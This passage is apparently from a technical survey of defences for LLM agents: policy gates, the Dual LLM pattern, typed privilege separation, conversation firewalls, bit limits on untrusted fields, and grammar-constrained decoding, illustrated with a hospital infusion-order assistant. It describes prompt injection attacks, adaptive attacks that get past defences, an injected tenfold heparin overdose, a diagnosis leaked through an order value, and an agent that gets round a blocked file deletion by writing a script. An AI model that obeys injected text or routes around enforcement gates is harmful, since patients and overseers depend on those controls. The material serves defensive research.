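Adding a written policy to the prompt can increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on 200 computer security incidents, with and without a policy in the prompt. The same policy slightly reduced violations by gpt-5.2 but greatly increased those by claude-sonnet-4-6.

### Rules that software enforces

Developers enforce permissions by putting a program between the model and its tools. The program checks each call the model proposes against the rules and carries out only the calls that comply. This works even if the model misunderstood a rule or never saw it.

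*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into a gate of this kind and tests it on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) writes its rules in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases. In one of its tests, agents need a supervisor's approval before looking up official drug labels.

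| Test | Model | What counts as a failure | Rule in the prompt only | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (Yu and colleagues) | gemma-4-26B | Calls that change data and break the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | The same | 86.9% | 7.1% |
| Shop (Yu and colleagues) | gemma-4-26B | The same | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Drug labels (Palumbo and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Runs with unapproved access | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

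The airline figures depend on a strict reading of the customer confirmation rule. A looser reading lowers the first figure from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent, which is still a lot of violations.

These models are not especially strong, but Palumbo and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on airline tasks, keeping the policy in the prompt both with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised average task success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, although Gemini's score fell from 82.5 to 81.0. The monitor returns its reason for blocking a call, so the agent can correct the call and try again.

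Outside help can also improve how well a model follows a procedure. CNL-P's worker block only describes a workflow to the model. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converts a policy into a workflow graph, which a verifier consults at each user turn to tell the agent what to do next. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task rose from 0.42 to 0.62. The verifier is itself a language model, so it can't guarantee that the agent follows the policy.

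A gate can block only the actions it checks, so an agent barred from deleting a file with one tool might write a script that deletes it. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system, detected 77.2 per cent of violations, while three methods that monitor tool calls detected 34 to 40 per cent. A gate also can't enforce rules that require judgement, such as the ward's instruction about patients who look unwell. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that simple programmed checks can enforce many safety requirements, but that others still depend on a model's judgement.

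### When the enforced rule is wrong

In most of these systems, a language model turns the English policy into rules. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed for logging in. Their compiler checks for structural faults like this without using a language model, and it repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 per cent for the shop.

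Errors of meaning are harder to find than errors of form. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, describe an earlier system of theirs that ran five structural tests on access rules. When they planted errors of meaning, the tests caught only 9.2 per cent of them. An example of such an error is a rule that opens a patient's whole record when the original sentence allows access only to the medical identifier. CNL-P's perfect score was for catching errors of form, so the 9.2 per cent figure is a better guide to how well such checks catch a wrong constraint.

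In the new system, the model fills in a fixed template that records who may or may not do what, to which resource and under which condition. All 714 test sentences produced valid rules, and 95.7 per cent of those rules were faithful translations. In another check, the system translates each rule back into English and a language model compares it with the original sentence. This check found 26 of the 31 unfaithful translations.

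In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) study the case closest to the hospital's. They had Gemini 3 Pro translate an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar, an access-rule language from Amazon Web Services. A program checked the rules for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the English. The rules blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even in ordinary tasks with no attacker.

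Mondl and colleagues present this as better coverage of the policy than earlier hand-written rules achieved. It could equally mean that the rules are unusable, since a ward would switch off a gate that stopped nearly every order. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before it writes anything, and the benchmark's designers had no such policy in mind. The test did not measure how much legitimate work the agent could still do.

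The people who know what the rules should be also tend to lack a way to enforce them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that 5 of 14 policy mechanisms in commercial products rely on the model to obey a text. End users' rules generally go into such texts, while developers can write rules that software enforces. A controlled natural language could narrow this gap if a ward pharmacist could read and correct the same rule that the gate applies. CNL-P doesn't allow this, because its constraints reach the model as prose. NOMOS and the Cedar system translate ordinary English into formal rules, so the pharmacist would have to review a notation made for programmers.

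## Does reducing untrusted text to fixed fields stop prompt injection?

The hospital can't make outside doctors write their referral letters in a controlled natural language, but it can translate each letter into one before the assistant acts. One model reads the letter and fills in a drug, a rate and a duration. A second model, which never sees the letter, decides what to do with those values. If every field is closed, an attacker can no longer give the second model a new task. The attacker can still influence the values, and a wrong drug, rate or duration may kill a patient.

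### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes the basic arrangement of two models and one ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take control of it at any moment. The program, called the controller, passes messages between them but doesn't show the privileged model any free text that the quarantined model wrote.

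The privileged model can still handle such text by name. Suppose a nurse asks for a summary of the latest referral letter.

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the letter and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the letter to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the nurse reads the summary.

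The privileged model receives only the variables' names, so a hostile sentence in the letter can't make it call a tool. The sentence can still distort the summary, and Willison warns that the result may deceive whoever reads it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two more elaborate systems, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL turns the user's request into steps in a Python-like language. Willison explains that it then checks the inputs and outputs of each step to make sure data goes only to the right places.

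FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). When a tool returns something less trusted or more confidential than the conversation so far, FIDES hides it from the model in a variable. Before each tool call with real consequences, a program checks the labels against a policy. For example, a policy might let the agent send a message only if trusted text determined the choice of tool and the recipient, but allow the message body to come from any source. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as office work and banking. Some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding data in variables was not enough on its own.

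Hiding all untrusted text from the privileged model rules out many useful tasks. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the same sequence of tool calls works for any data. An agent can forward three emails without knowing what they say, but it can't complete the tasks on a to-do list without learning what they are. The hospital's assistant could extract an order from a letter and put it in a pharmacist's queue without showing the order to the privileged model. It couldn't follow the rule "If the letter asks for a blood thinner, look up the latest clotting test first", because the next tool call depends on what the letter asks for.

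Restricting what passes between models can leave an agent unable to do its task. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repair software from bug reports that anyone can submit. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2 per cent of the bugs. Its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, was 97.0 per cent. Both figures fell to zero when Hu and colleagues separated the models and let nothing pass back from the quarantined one. The privileged agent could not fix the bugs because it had a large body of code but no information about what was wrong with it.

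CaMeL did better on AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 30.9 per cent of tasks, while the undefended agent completed 61.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues had cut CaMeL's retries to save money, which may have lowered its score, but even its designers reported only about 35 per cent.

An alternative is to let the model read the letter but take away its tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant to prove that an injection can leak nothing the task wouldn't have revealed anyway if a monitor revokes every tool the injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. The proof covers attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages, and it assumes that each injection makes a single call. But an assistant that loses its ordering tool whenever it opens a letter would be useless to the hospital.

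In *StruQ* (2024), by contrast, the acting model reads the untrusted text but treats it as data. A program puts the developer's prompt and the data in separate parts of a "structured query", and the model is trained to follow only the prompt. The only structure is the boundary between the two parts. The data is still free prose, and the protection depends on how well the model has learned to ignore instructions in it. In the experiments, the models were secure against a wide range of attacks written by people, but attacks optimised by a program still sometimes succeeded, though less often than before.

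Training also gives little assurance against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around a particular defence. Dongol cites Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. If a closed field has no room for an instruction, an attacker can't get one through by rewording it.

### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

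Willison's original proposal allowed one exception to the rule against passing text back. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, a program can check that the answer is in the set and then pass it on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole design on this exception. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and items from a list that the designer has vetted. Any other text stays in a variable. The model provider's software restricts the answer to these types during generation.

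Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in a defended and an undefended version. They chose tasks in which the privileged model must base decisions on untrusted text.

The shopping agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits the user's request. An attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted customer reviews to steer the agent away from the right product. In the defended version, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. A single hostile reviewer can corrupt two scores, which barely changes the medians if there are many honest reviews.

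The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may try to extract private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed timetable. The privileged agent checks these slots against the calendar and accepts one or proposes others. A separate model then writes the reply without seeing the email thread.

The bug-fixing agent needs a more elaborate arrangement.

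1. The quarantined model reads the bug report and explores a copy of the code. It returns the kind of bug, chosen from a list of about 50, an estimate of how extensive the repair will be and a list of suspicious passages. Each passage consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role from a fixed list.
2. A planner that has not seen the report writes three repair plans from this information.
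3. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent repairs a clean copy of the code, using the chosen plan and the list of passages.

The plans are ordinary prose, but this is safe because the planner never read any untrusted text.

| Agent | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
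|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The design explains the zeros, because the planted instructions could not reach the privileged model. The experiments used one fixed attack text per agent, which would be weak evidence if the defence relied on training. The guarantee covers only injected instructions, and Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information.

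The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance because their decisions depend on information that fits the fields. A scheduler, for example, needs only a time slot from an email. The shopping result is less reassuring than the calendar result, because even the undefended shopping agent failed at almost four tasks in five.

The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to losing the natural-language context in real bug reports, which is often key to the repair. Suppose a user reports that a calendar function starts the week on Sunday instead of Monday. The quarantined model can identify the right file and lines and classify the problem as a logic flaw, but it has no field for "Monday", so the privileged agent must work out the intended behaviour from the code.

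Letting the agent choose its own questions makes fixed types more flexible. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that browse the web. A program replaces comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model any question about a hidden part, but must specify a closed type for the answer, such as a date or a number. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, the agents did about as well as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened attacks in a separate test succeeded.

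Some tasks on GitLab, a platform for software projects, required text because a date or number can't answer questions such as "What new feature is this issue requesting?" For these tasks, Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first. The agent's success rate then matched that of the undefended agent, but security depended on users recognising malicious text.

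The guarantee also requires every untrusted part of the page to be labelled correctly. When a language model labelled the parts using the page's structure, it left some untrusted parts visible on two of the three websites tested.

Hu and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee for better performance. In their Twin Agent design, the quarantined model sends short free-text hints to the privileged model, and a detector screens each hint. In the bug-fixing test, hints were limited to 100 characters, and the agent fixed 62.5 per cent of bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent. Jacob and colleagues' typed version fixed 45.0 per cent with the same underlying model, on a slightly different selection from the same benchmark.

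All ordinary attacks on Twin Agent failed in this test, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7 per cent). When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded again. This suggests that the successes were largely due to luck, but a real attacker can keep trying.

### JSON with free-text fields

A message in JSON can still have fields that hold free text. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested how much protection comes from the format and how much from separating the models. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of these, 649 (2.83 per cent) succeeded against an undefended agent using gpt-5-mini. They then ran those 649 against three defences.

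| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that puts emails into JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, with a free-form summary passed between them | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with a JSON summary passed between them | 0 | 0% |

In the version with one agent, the model that reads the hostile email can also send messages, so it may obey the email regardless of the summary's format. In the other two versions, the agent that reads the email has no tool for sending email, and the agent that has one never sees the original message.

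The experiment clearly supports separation, but it can't show that JSON adds anything, because the difference between two successes and none in 649 attempts could easily be chance. The percentages probably overstate how well all three defences work. Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already succeeded once, and since a model's output can vary from run to run, some would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence.

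The JSON summary has fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items. The body summary is free text, so it can contain an attacker's instruction. In the version with both defences, injected content reached 63.7 per cent of the summaries. A program searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar attack phrases, but it only recorded matches and didn't block them. The acting agent received the injected content but didn't act on it. Cheng and Tsao think this is because the summary removes the persuasive context that made the original message effective.

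That explanation is plausible for these attacks, but nobody had designed them to survive a summary. Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that their defence would weaken if attackers learned to put usable instructions into the JSON fields. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that attackers could do this. Their adaptive attack made the reading agent copy a planted message into its hint in every trial. The hint had room for an instruction, and the acting agent usually resisted the message because of its training and prompt. Willison's rule against passing free text to the privileged model is meant to avoid relying on that resistance.

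### Translating a conversation into a closed protocol

The designs so far mostly reduce a document to the few facts that one task needs. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole conversation, in which an assistant negotiates with an outside company's possibly hostile agent, for example to book a holiday. The Language Converter Firewall translates each incoming message into a small artificial language for that kind of task. It works in four stages, the first before the assistant is deployed.

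1. A model reads harmless conversations from the same field and lists the kinds of information they contain. For each kind, it specifies a fixed list of values, a type such as a number or a date, or, as a last resort, text for proper names. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave attacks out of these examples, because otherwise the language might acquire a field for something that only an attacker wants, such as a full medical history. A person can review the result.
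2. When a message arrives, a model converts it into these fields. An attacker may be able to manipulate this model.
3. An ordinary program checks the output. It deletes any field that the language does not contain and any value that is not on the list, has the wrong type or is out of range.
4. The program replaces every name with an identifier such as `hotel_1` and keeps a record of the originals. When the assistant replies, the program puts the real names back.

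The last stage replaces proper names with identifiers, so if an attacker puts an instruction in a hotel's name, the assistant never sees it. In the hospital, the same method could replace the referring doctor's name with `doctor_1`. Drug names wouldn't need replacing, because they come from a fixed list.

In one of the paper's examples, a travel agent sends a message offering two hotels in Berlin. The agent also asks for the user's budget and for the name of the user's employer, saying that many companies get discounts. The table shows what happens to some of the fields the model extracts.

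| Extracted field | Result |
|---|---|
| `price_per_night: 145.0` | Kept, because it is a valid number |
| `star_rating: 4` | Kept, because it is a whole number from 1 to 5 |
| `property_name: Marriott` | Replaced with `hotel_1` |
| `employer_name_needed: yes` | Deleted, because the language has no such field |
| `persuasion_context: "savings"` | Deleted, because the language has no such field |
| `budget_confirmation_needed: yes` | Kept, because both the field and the value are valid |

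Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their system on 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. The attacking agents tried either to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, such as by exceeding a budget or sending an unauthorised email (security attacks), or to extract personal information (privacy attacks). They could change their approach from message to message, which is a harder test than a fixed text, but they were instructed to give up an attempt that had failed for a few turns. A language model judged each attack's success by comparing the outcome with written criteria.

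The full system includes a second firewall, which makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by reducing a home address to a region. With both firewalls and GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from 60.39 to 3.42 per cent for security attacks and from 84.68 to 10.20 per cent for privacy attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested each firewall alone on the travel tasks to separate their effects.

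| Firewalls in use (travel, GPT-5) | Successful security attacks | Successful privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.32% | 88.51% |
| Data firewall only | 30.77% | 29.33% |
| Language converter only | 1.09% | 20.67% |
| Both | 3.26% | 7.77% |

The language converter accounts for almost all of the protection against security attacks. The difference between 1.09 and 3.26 per cent is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the data firewall did harm. The assistant also remained useful. During these attacks, its travel plans covered 94.49 per cent of what the user needed with the converter alone and 95.44 per cent with no firewall.

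About a fifth of privacy attacks succeeded despite the converter, because asking for information is often legitimate. A travel agent may need to know the budget, for example, so the language has a yes-or-no field for whether the agent asked for it. When that field is "yes", the assistant may reveal more than it should, as models often do even when nobody is manipulating them.

About three-quarters of the security failures that remained under both firewalls involved manipulating the user's preferences. Most of these were in insurance, where the outside agent offered real products or extras that the user did not need. The offers were well formed and relevant, so the checking program did not delete them. The rest were mistakes the assistant made without being manipulated.

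Abdelnabi and colleagues say that their method works best in domains where designers can list most of the vocabulary, and that it is impossible for general-purpose applications such as a search engine. A referral letter falls between the two, because the order fits three closed fields but the patient's history and the doctor's reasons do not.

### What the attacker keeps

Closed fields limit how much information an attacker can send to the privileged model, and one can calculate the limit. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A message that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits. For the hospital's order language, that gives

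log₂(40 × 200 × 24) = log₂ 192,000 ≈ 17.6 bits

The table compares this with messages from other designs. The last row assumes the 95 characters on a standard American keyboard.

| What reaches the privileged model | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer in FIDES | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three fixed words | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Two scores for a review (Jacob and colleagues) | 121 | 6.9 bits |
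| One infusion order | 192,000 | 17.6 bits |
| One hint of 100 characters (Hu and colleagues) | 95¹⁰⁰ | about 657 bits |

The limit of 17.6 bits is less than the information in three typed characters, which is too little to carry a new instruction, such as one to email a patient's record to a stranger. The hospital should let the quarantined model report that a letter contains no clear order, so that it never has to invent one. This adds one value and barely raises the limit.

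The row with three fixed words comes from *L3M* (2026), in which a quarantined model reads a public web page and answers a question about it. Each answer is limited to 1.6 bits only if its timing and any failures reveal nothing more. If the privileged agent also opens the page, the limit no longer protects it.

The limits also add up across letters, so ten letters could carry 176 bits. Jacob and colleagues keep their lists short because a long list of numbers can encode text. A number field needs a range as well as a type, because a field that accepts any whole number can carry an unlimited amount of information. The order language, for example, allows rates only from 1 to 200.

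Fixed fields can still leak secrets from the quarantined model's other inputs. In Dongol's analysis of the Dual LLM pattern, an injection can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but that answer may depend on everything the model received, including secrets. Suppose the hospital gives the quarantined model the patient's record along with the letter, and sends the referring practice a copy of the order. An attacker at the practice could make the proposed rate depend on whether the patient has a certain disease, then work out the diagnosis from the rate on the copy. To prevent this, the hospital should give the quarantined model only the letter.

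A message that carries few bits can still do serious harm. Hidden text in a letter could make the quarantined model change a heparin rate from 20 mL per hour to 200, the tenfold overdose that passes every check on form, range and total volume. The privileged model would still carry out its own task correctly, so a test that counted only hijacked agents would record no successful attack.

The cap on total volume shows the same thing. It rules out almost a quarter of the possible orders, but it lowers the limit by only 0.4 bits and still allows the overdose. In other cases a single wrong bit could be fatal, such as when the field records whether a patient is allergic to a drug.

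Removing the original text can even make a false value harder to notice. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an assistant has fewer reasons to suspect an invented offer once the offer's sales language is gone. In the hospital, a model might notice that one line of the letter contradicts the rest if it read the whole letter, but not if it received only a drug and two numbers.

How much a false value matters depends partly on how many sources the system consults. When Nikolić and colleagues' agent assesses a product, it sends each review to the quarantined model separately, so an attacker must control many reviews to change the overall result. Willison describes a similar pattern for an agent that sends this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can only answer yes or no when asked whether it is relevant. An attacker cannot use a hostile file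 to change the answers about other files, but can still get that file sent to accounts as an invoice. A referral letter is usually the only source for its order, so the hospital has no other sources to outweigh a false value.

The hospital could compare the values with information that the attacker can't alter. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest checking numbers against trusted reference data, and Nikolić and colleagues point to rules on individual actions and user confirmation for sensitive ones. A program could compare the rate with the usual range for that drug at the patient's weight, or a pharmacist could phone the referring doctor. A range check would catch a gross overdose but miss a dose that is normal for most patients and wrong for this one.

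Another option is to limit the quarantined model to choices that are all acceptable. A pharmacist could approve three possible orders for a patient in advance, and the model would only choose among them. An attacker would then control at most 1.6 bits, and the worst outcome would be an approved order that the doctor hadn't requested. The pharmacist can review all three orders completely, which nobody could do for every instruction that a free-text field might hold. But the assistant could no longer propose an unusual order, even when the letter contains a justified request for one.

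## How can a model be made to write only what a grammar allows?

Closed fields protect the hospital only if the quarantined model can't write anything outside them. A prompt can't ensure this, but constrained decoding can, because the software that picks each token excludes any that would break the grammar. Restricting the form of the output this way can also change its content.

### The mask

The program that applies the grammar is usually called an engine. It repeats the same steps for every token.

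1. A parser reads the text so far and records its state, meaning where the text stands in the grammar.
2. The engine works out which tokens could come next. A token passes if the text plus that token is still the beginning of at least one complete valid string.
3. The engine turns the result into a mask, a list with a yes or no for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
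5. The software picks a token and adds it to the text. The special token that ends the output passes only when the text is already a complete valid string.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the formula. Let s be the text so far, p(t | s) the model's probability for the token t, and V(s) the set of tokens that pass. The new probability is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if t is in V(s), and 0 otherwise

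where Z(s) is the total probability the model gave to the tokens in V(s).

Every order in the hospital's language begins with "Give". Suppose that "Give" and "G" are the only tokens that can start an order, and that the model's probabilities are as follows.

| First token | Model's probability | Passes? | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| "Give" | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
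| "Start" | 0.08 | No | 0 |
| "G" | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.02 | No | 0 |

Here Z is 0.40, so dividing 0.36 by Z gives 0.90. A few tokens later, the text might read "Give heparin at 20". The mask allows " mL" because the rate could be complete, and "0" because it could become 200, but it blocks "5" because 205 is out of range. Both the correct rate and a tenfold overdose are therefore allowed, and the choice between them depends only on the model's probabilities.

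### What each class of grammar can enforce

The simplest grammars are regular expressions, which are patterns such as "one to three digits". A program can convert any regular expression into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads text. Regular expressions can describe dates, fixed lists and JSON messages with a fixed set of fields. They can describe any finite language, including the hospital's order language.

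Context-free grammars have rules that can refer to themselves, so structures can nest to any depth. A finite-state machine can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would need a new state for each level. A parser for a context-free grammar keeps a stack, adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. This is enough to handle nested JSON and most programming language syntax.

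Some rules can't be expressed in either class. For example, a context-free grammar can't require a program to declare each variable before using it if programmers can choose any names. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Synchromesh, a system that adds such rules to the mask.

"The rate must not exceed the limit for this drug" looks like another such rule, because it links two fields. But there are only 40 drugs, so if each has a fixed limit, an engineer can write a separate rule for each. With invented limits, the grammar might begin:

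```
order → "Give heparin at " rate_up_to_40 …
      | "Give saline at " rate_up_to_200 …
```

After "Give heparin at 20", the mask now blocks "0". If the limit depends on the patient's weight, no fixed grammar can encode it, so the hospital would have to generate a new grammar for each patient or check the finished order with another program.

Checking the finished order is often safer than using a mask, because a mask never rejects an order but changes the rest of what the model writes. Suppose an engineer builds the cap of 2,000 mL into the grammar, and the model is about to write an order for 200 mL per hour over 24 hours. At that rate, the cap allows at most 10 hours. If the model writes one digit at a time, it writes "2", the mask blocks "4", and the order comes out as 2 hours. This is within the cap, but it isn't what anyone asked for. A separate check would have stopped the original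 order and alerted a pharmacist.

### How engines keep masking fast

Tokens rarely line up with a grammar's symbols. The token " hep", for example, contains the space after "Give" and the first three letters of a drug's name. Engines therefore use a lexer, which keeps track of the characters in an unfinished symbol, and a parser, which moves on only when the symbol is complete. After " hep", the parser hasn't moved on, but the lexer has already ruled out every drug name that doesn't start with "hep". *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that poor alignment between tokens and symbols can make a model's answers considerably less accurate.

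The engine also has many tokens to check. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Running the parser on every token at each step would be slow, so engines use shortcuts.

- Outlines converts the grammar into a finite-state machine and lists the valid tokens for each state in advance. Finding a mask then takes a single lookup, but the preparation can take several seconds.
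- XGrammar uses a parser with a stack. For each state, it sorts tokens in advance into those that always pass, those that never pass and those that depend on the rest of the stack. It has to check only the last group during generation.
- llguidance prepares almost nothing and computes each mask when the model needs it.

Preparation time matters most for agents, because their tools may change with every request. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds masks on demand and reuses the parts that different grammars share. This cut the preparation time for tool calls from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10.

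For a list as short as the hospital's, any of these methods would be good enough. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) measured how long engines take to restrict a model to a list of 100 names. llguidance took about 1 millisecond to prepare and 73 microseconds per mask, while XGrammar took 15 milliseconds and 5 microseconds.

In practice, running the model takes most of the time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a JSON constraint slowed output by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in tests on two models with 8 billion parameters in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Masking can also save time. In *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a model took about 15 milliseconds per token without a mask and 6 with Guidance, the framework built on llguidance. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as " mL per hour for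 " after a complete rate, Guidance inserts it without running the model for each token.

### How many schemas the engines support

Most developers give the engine a JSON schema, which lists the fields a message may have and the type of value each may hold. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. The table shows the results for an easy group of schemas that describe function calls and a hard group from the code-sharing site GitHub. "Obeyed" is the share of all schemas for which the model produced a valid output. "Obeyed if accepted" leaves out schemas that the engine rejected at the start.

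| Engine | Function calls: obeyed | Function calls: obeyed if accepted | Hard schemas: obeyed | Hard schemas: obeyed if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 97% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 93% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 96% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine rejected 91 per cent of the hard schemas, but its output obeyed every schema it accepted. A developer can work around a rejected schema, but gets no warning when an engine accepts a schema and then ignores part of it. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts.

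Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source engines on an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. If an engine ignored the upper limit on a number, the hospital's rate field could hold 900. The hospital should therefore validate every finished order with separate software, even if the engine is supposed to make that unnecessary.

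These figures describe versions from early 2025, and the Guidance project, whose own engine did best, published the benchmark. Newer tests still find bugs. Li and colleagues' parser stack study checked whether engines accept valid text. Most accepted more than 99 per cent of it, but Formatron rejected about a third of the queries in SQL, a database language, because it didn't accept renamed columns. The XGrammar-2 team, whose engine competes with llguidance, report that llguidance made one model return empty outputs and another drift from English into other languages when it ran inside one popular serving program. Such faults are easy to miss if a developer checks only that the output parses.

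### How masking changes the model's preferences

The mask allows any token that can lead to a valid string, however unlikely the model is to complete one after it. Suppose an output starts with either A or B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Without the mask, the model would complete a valid string in 10 per cent of cases after A and 90 per cent after B.

Suppose a model starts with token A 90 per cent of the time and token B 10 per cent of the time. Left to write freely, it produces a valid string 10 per cent of the time after A and 90 per cent of the time after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask allows both, and the model still picks A 90 per cent of the time. The mask then forces a valid ending. If the software instead let the model write freely and kept only the valid strings, those starting with A would make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09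 of all outputs, and those starting with B would make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Only 50 per cent of the valid strings would therefore start with A, compared with 90 per cent under masking.

The gap can be much larger. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that masking commits to an opening even when the most probable texts that start with it are invalid. If a valid ending followed A only once in 10,000 cases, masking would still pick A 90 per cent of the time, although only about 0.1 per cent of the valid strings the model writes without masking would start with A.

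Masking changes the ratios between valid strings, but it doesn't make any of them less probable. In the original example, valid strings starting with A rise from 9 to 90 per cent of all outputs, and those starting with B rise from 9 to 10 per cent. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never lowers the probability of a valid string, as long as the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same.

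Grammar-aligned decoding tries to preserve those ratios. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that if the model gives one valid string twice the probability of another, the constrained decoder should too. To do this one token at a time, the software would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid string if it continued from that token without constraints. In the example, A would get 0.9 × 0.1 and B would get 0.1 × 0.9, so the two would be equally probable.

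Computing that chance exactly is usually intractable because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² continuations of 20 tokens. The software could instead let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This gives the right ratios, but it wastes 82 per cent of the attempts in the example and becomes impractical when valid outputs are rare.

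ASAp, an approximate method, draws many samples and learns from each dead end, but Özgü and colleagues found that it took about 84 minutes to produce one query under a full SQL grammar. Their own method, SHIM, trains a small model in advance on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. The model estimates the chance of a valid ending from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token. On 14 small grammars, SHIM's probabilities were on average four to five times closer to the target than those of plain masking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. Results on four SQL queries were mixed, and plain masking came closest to the target on one.

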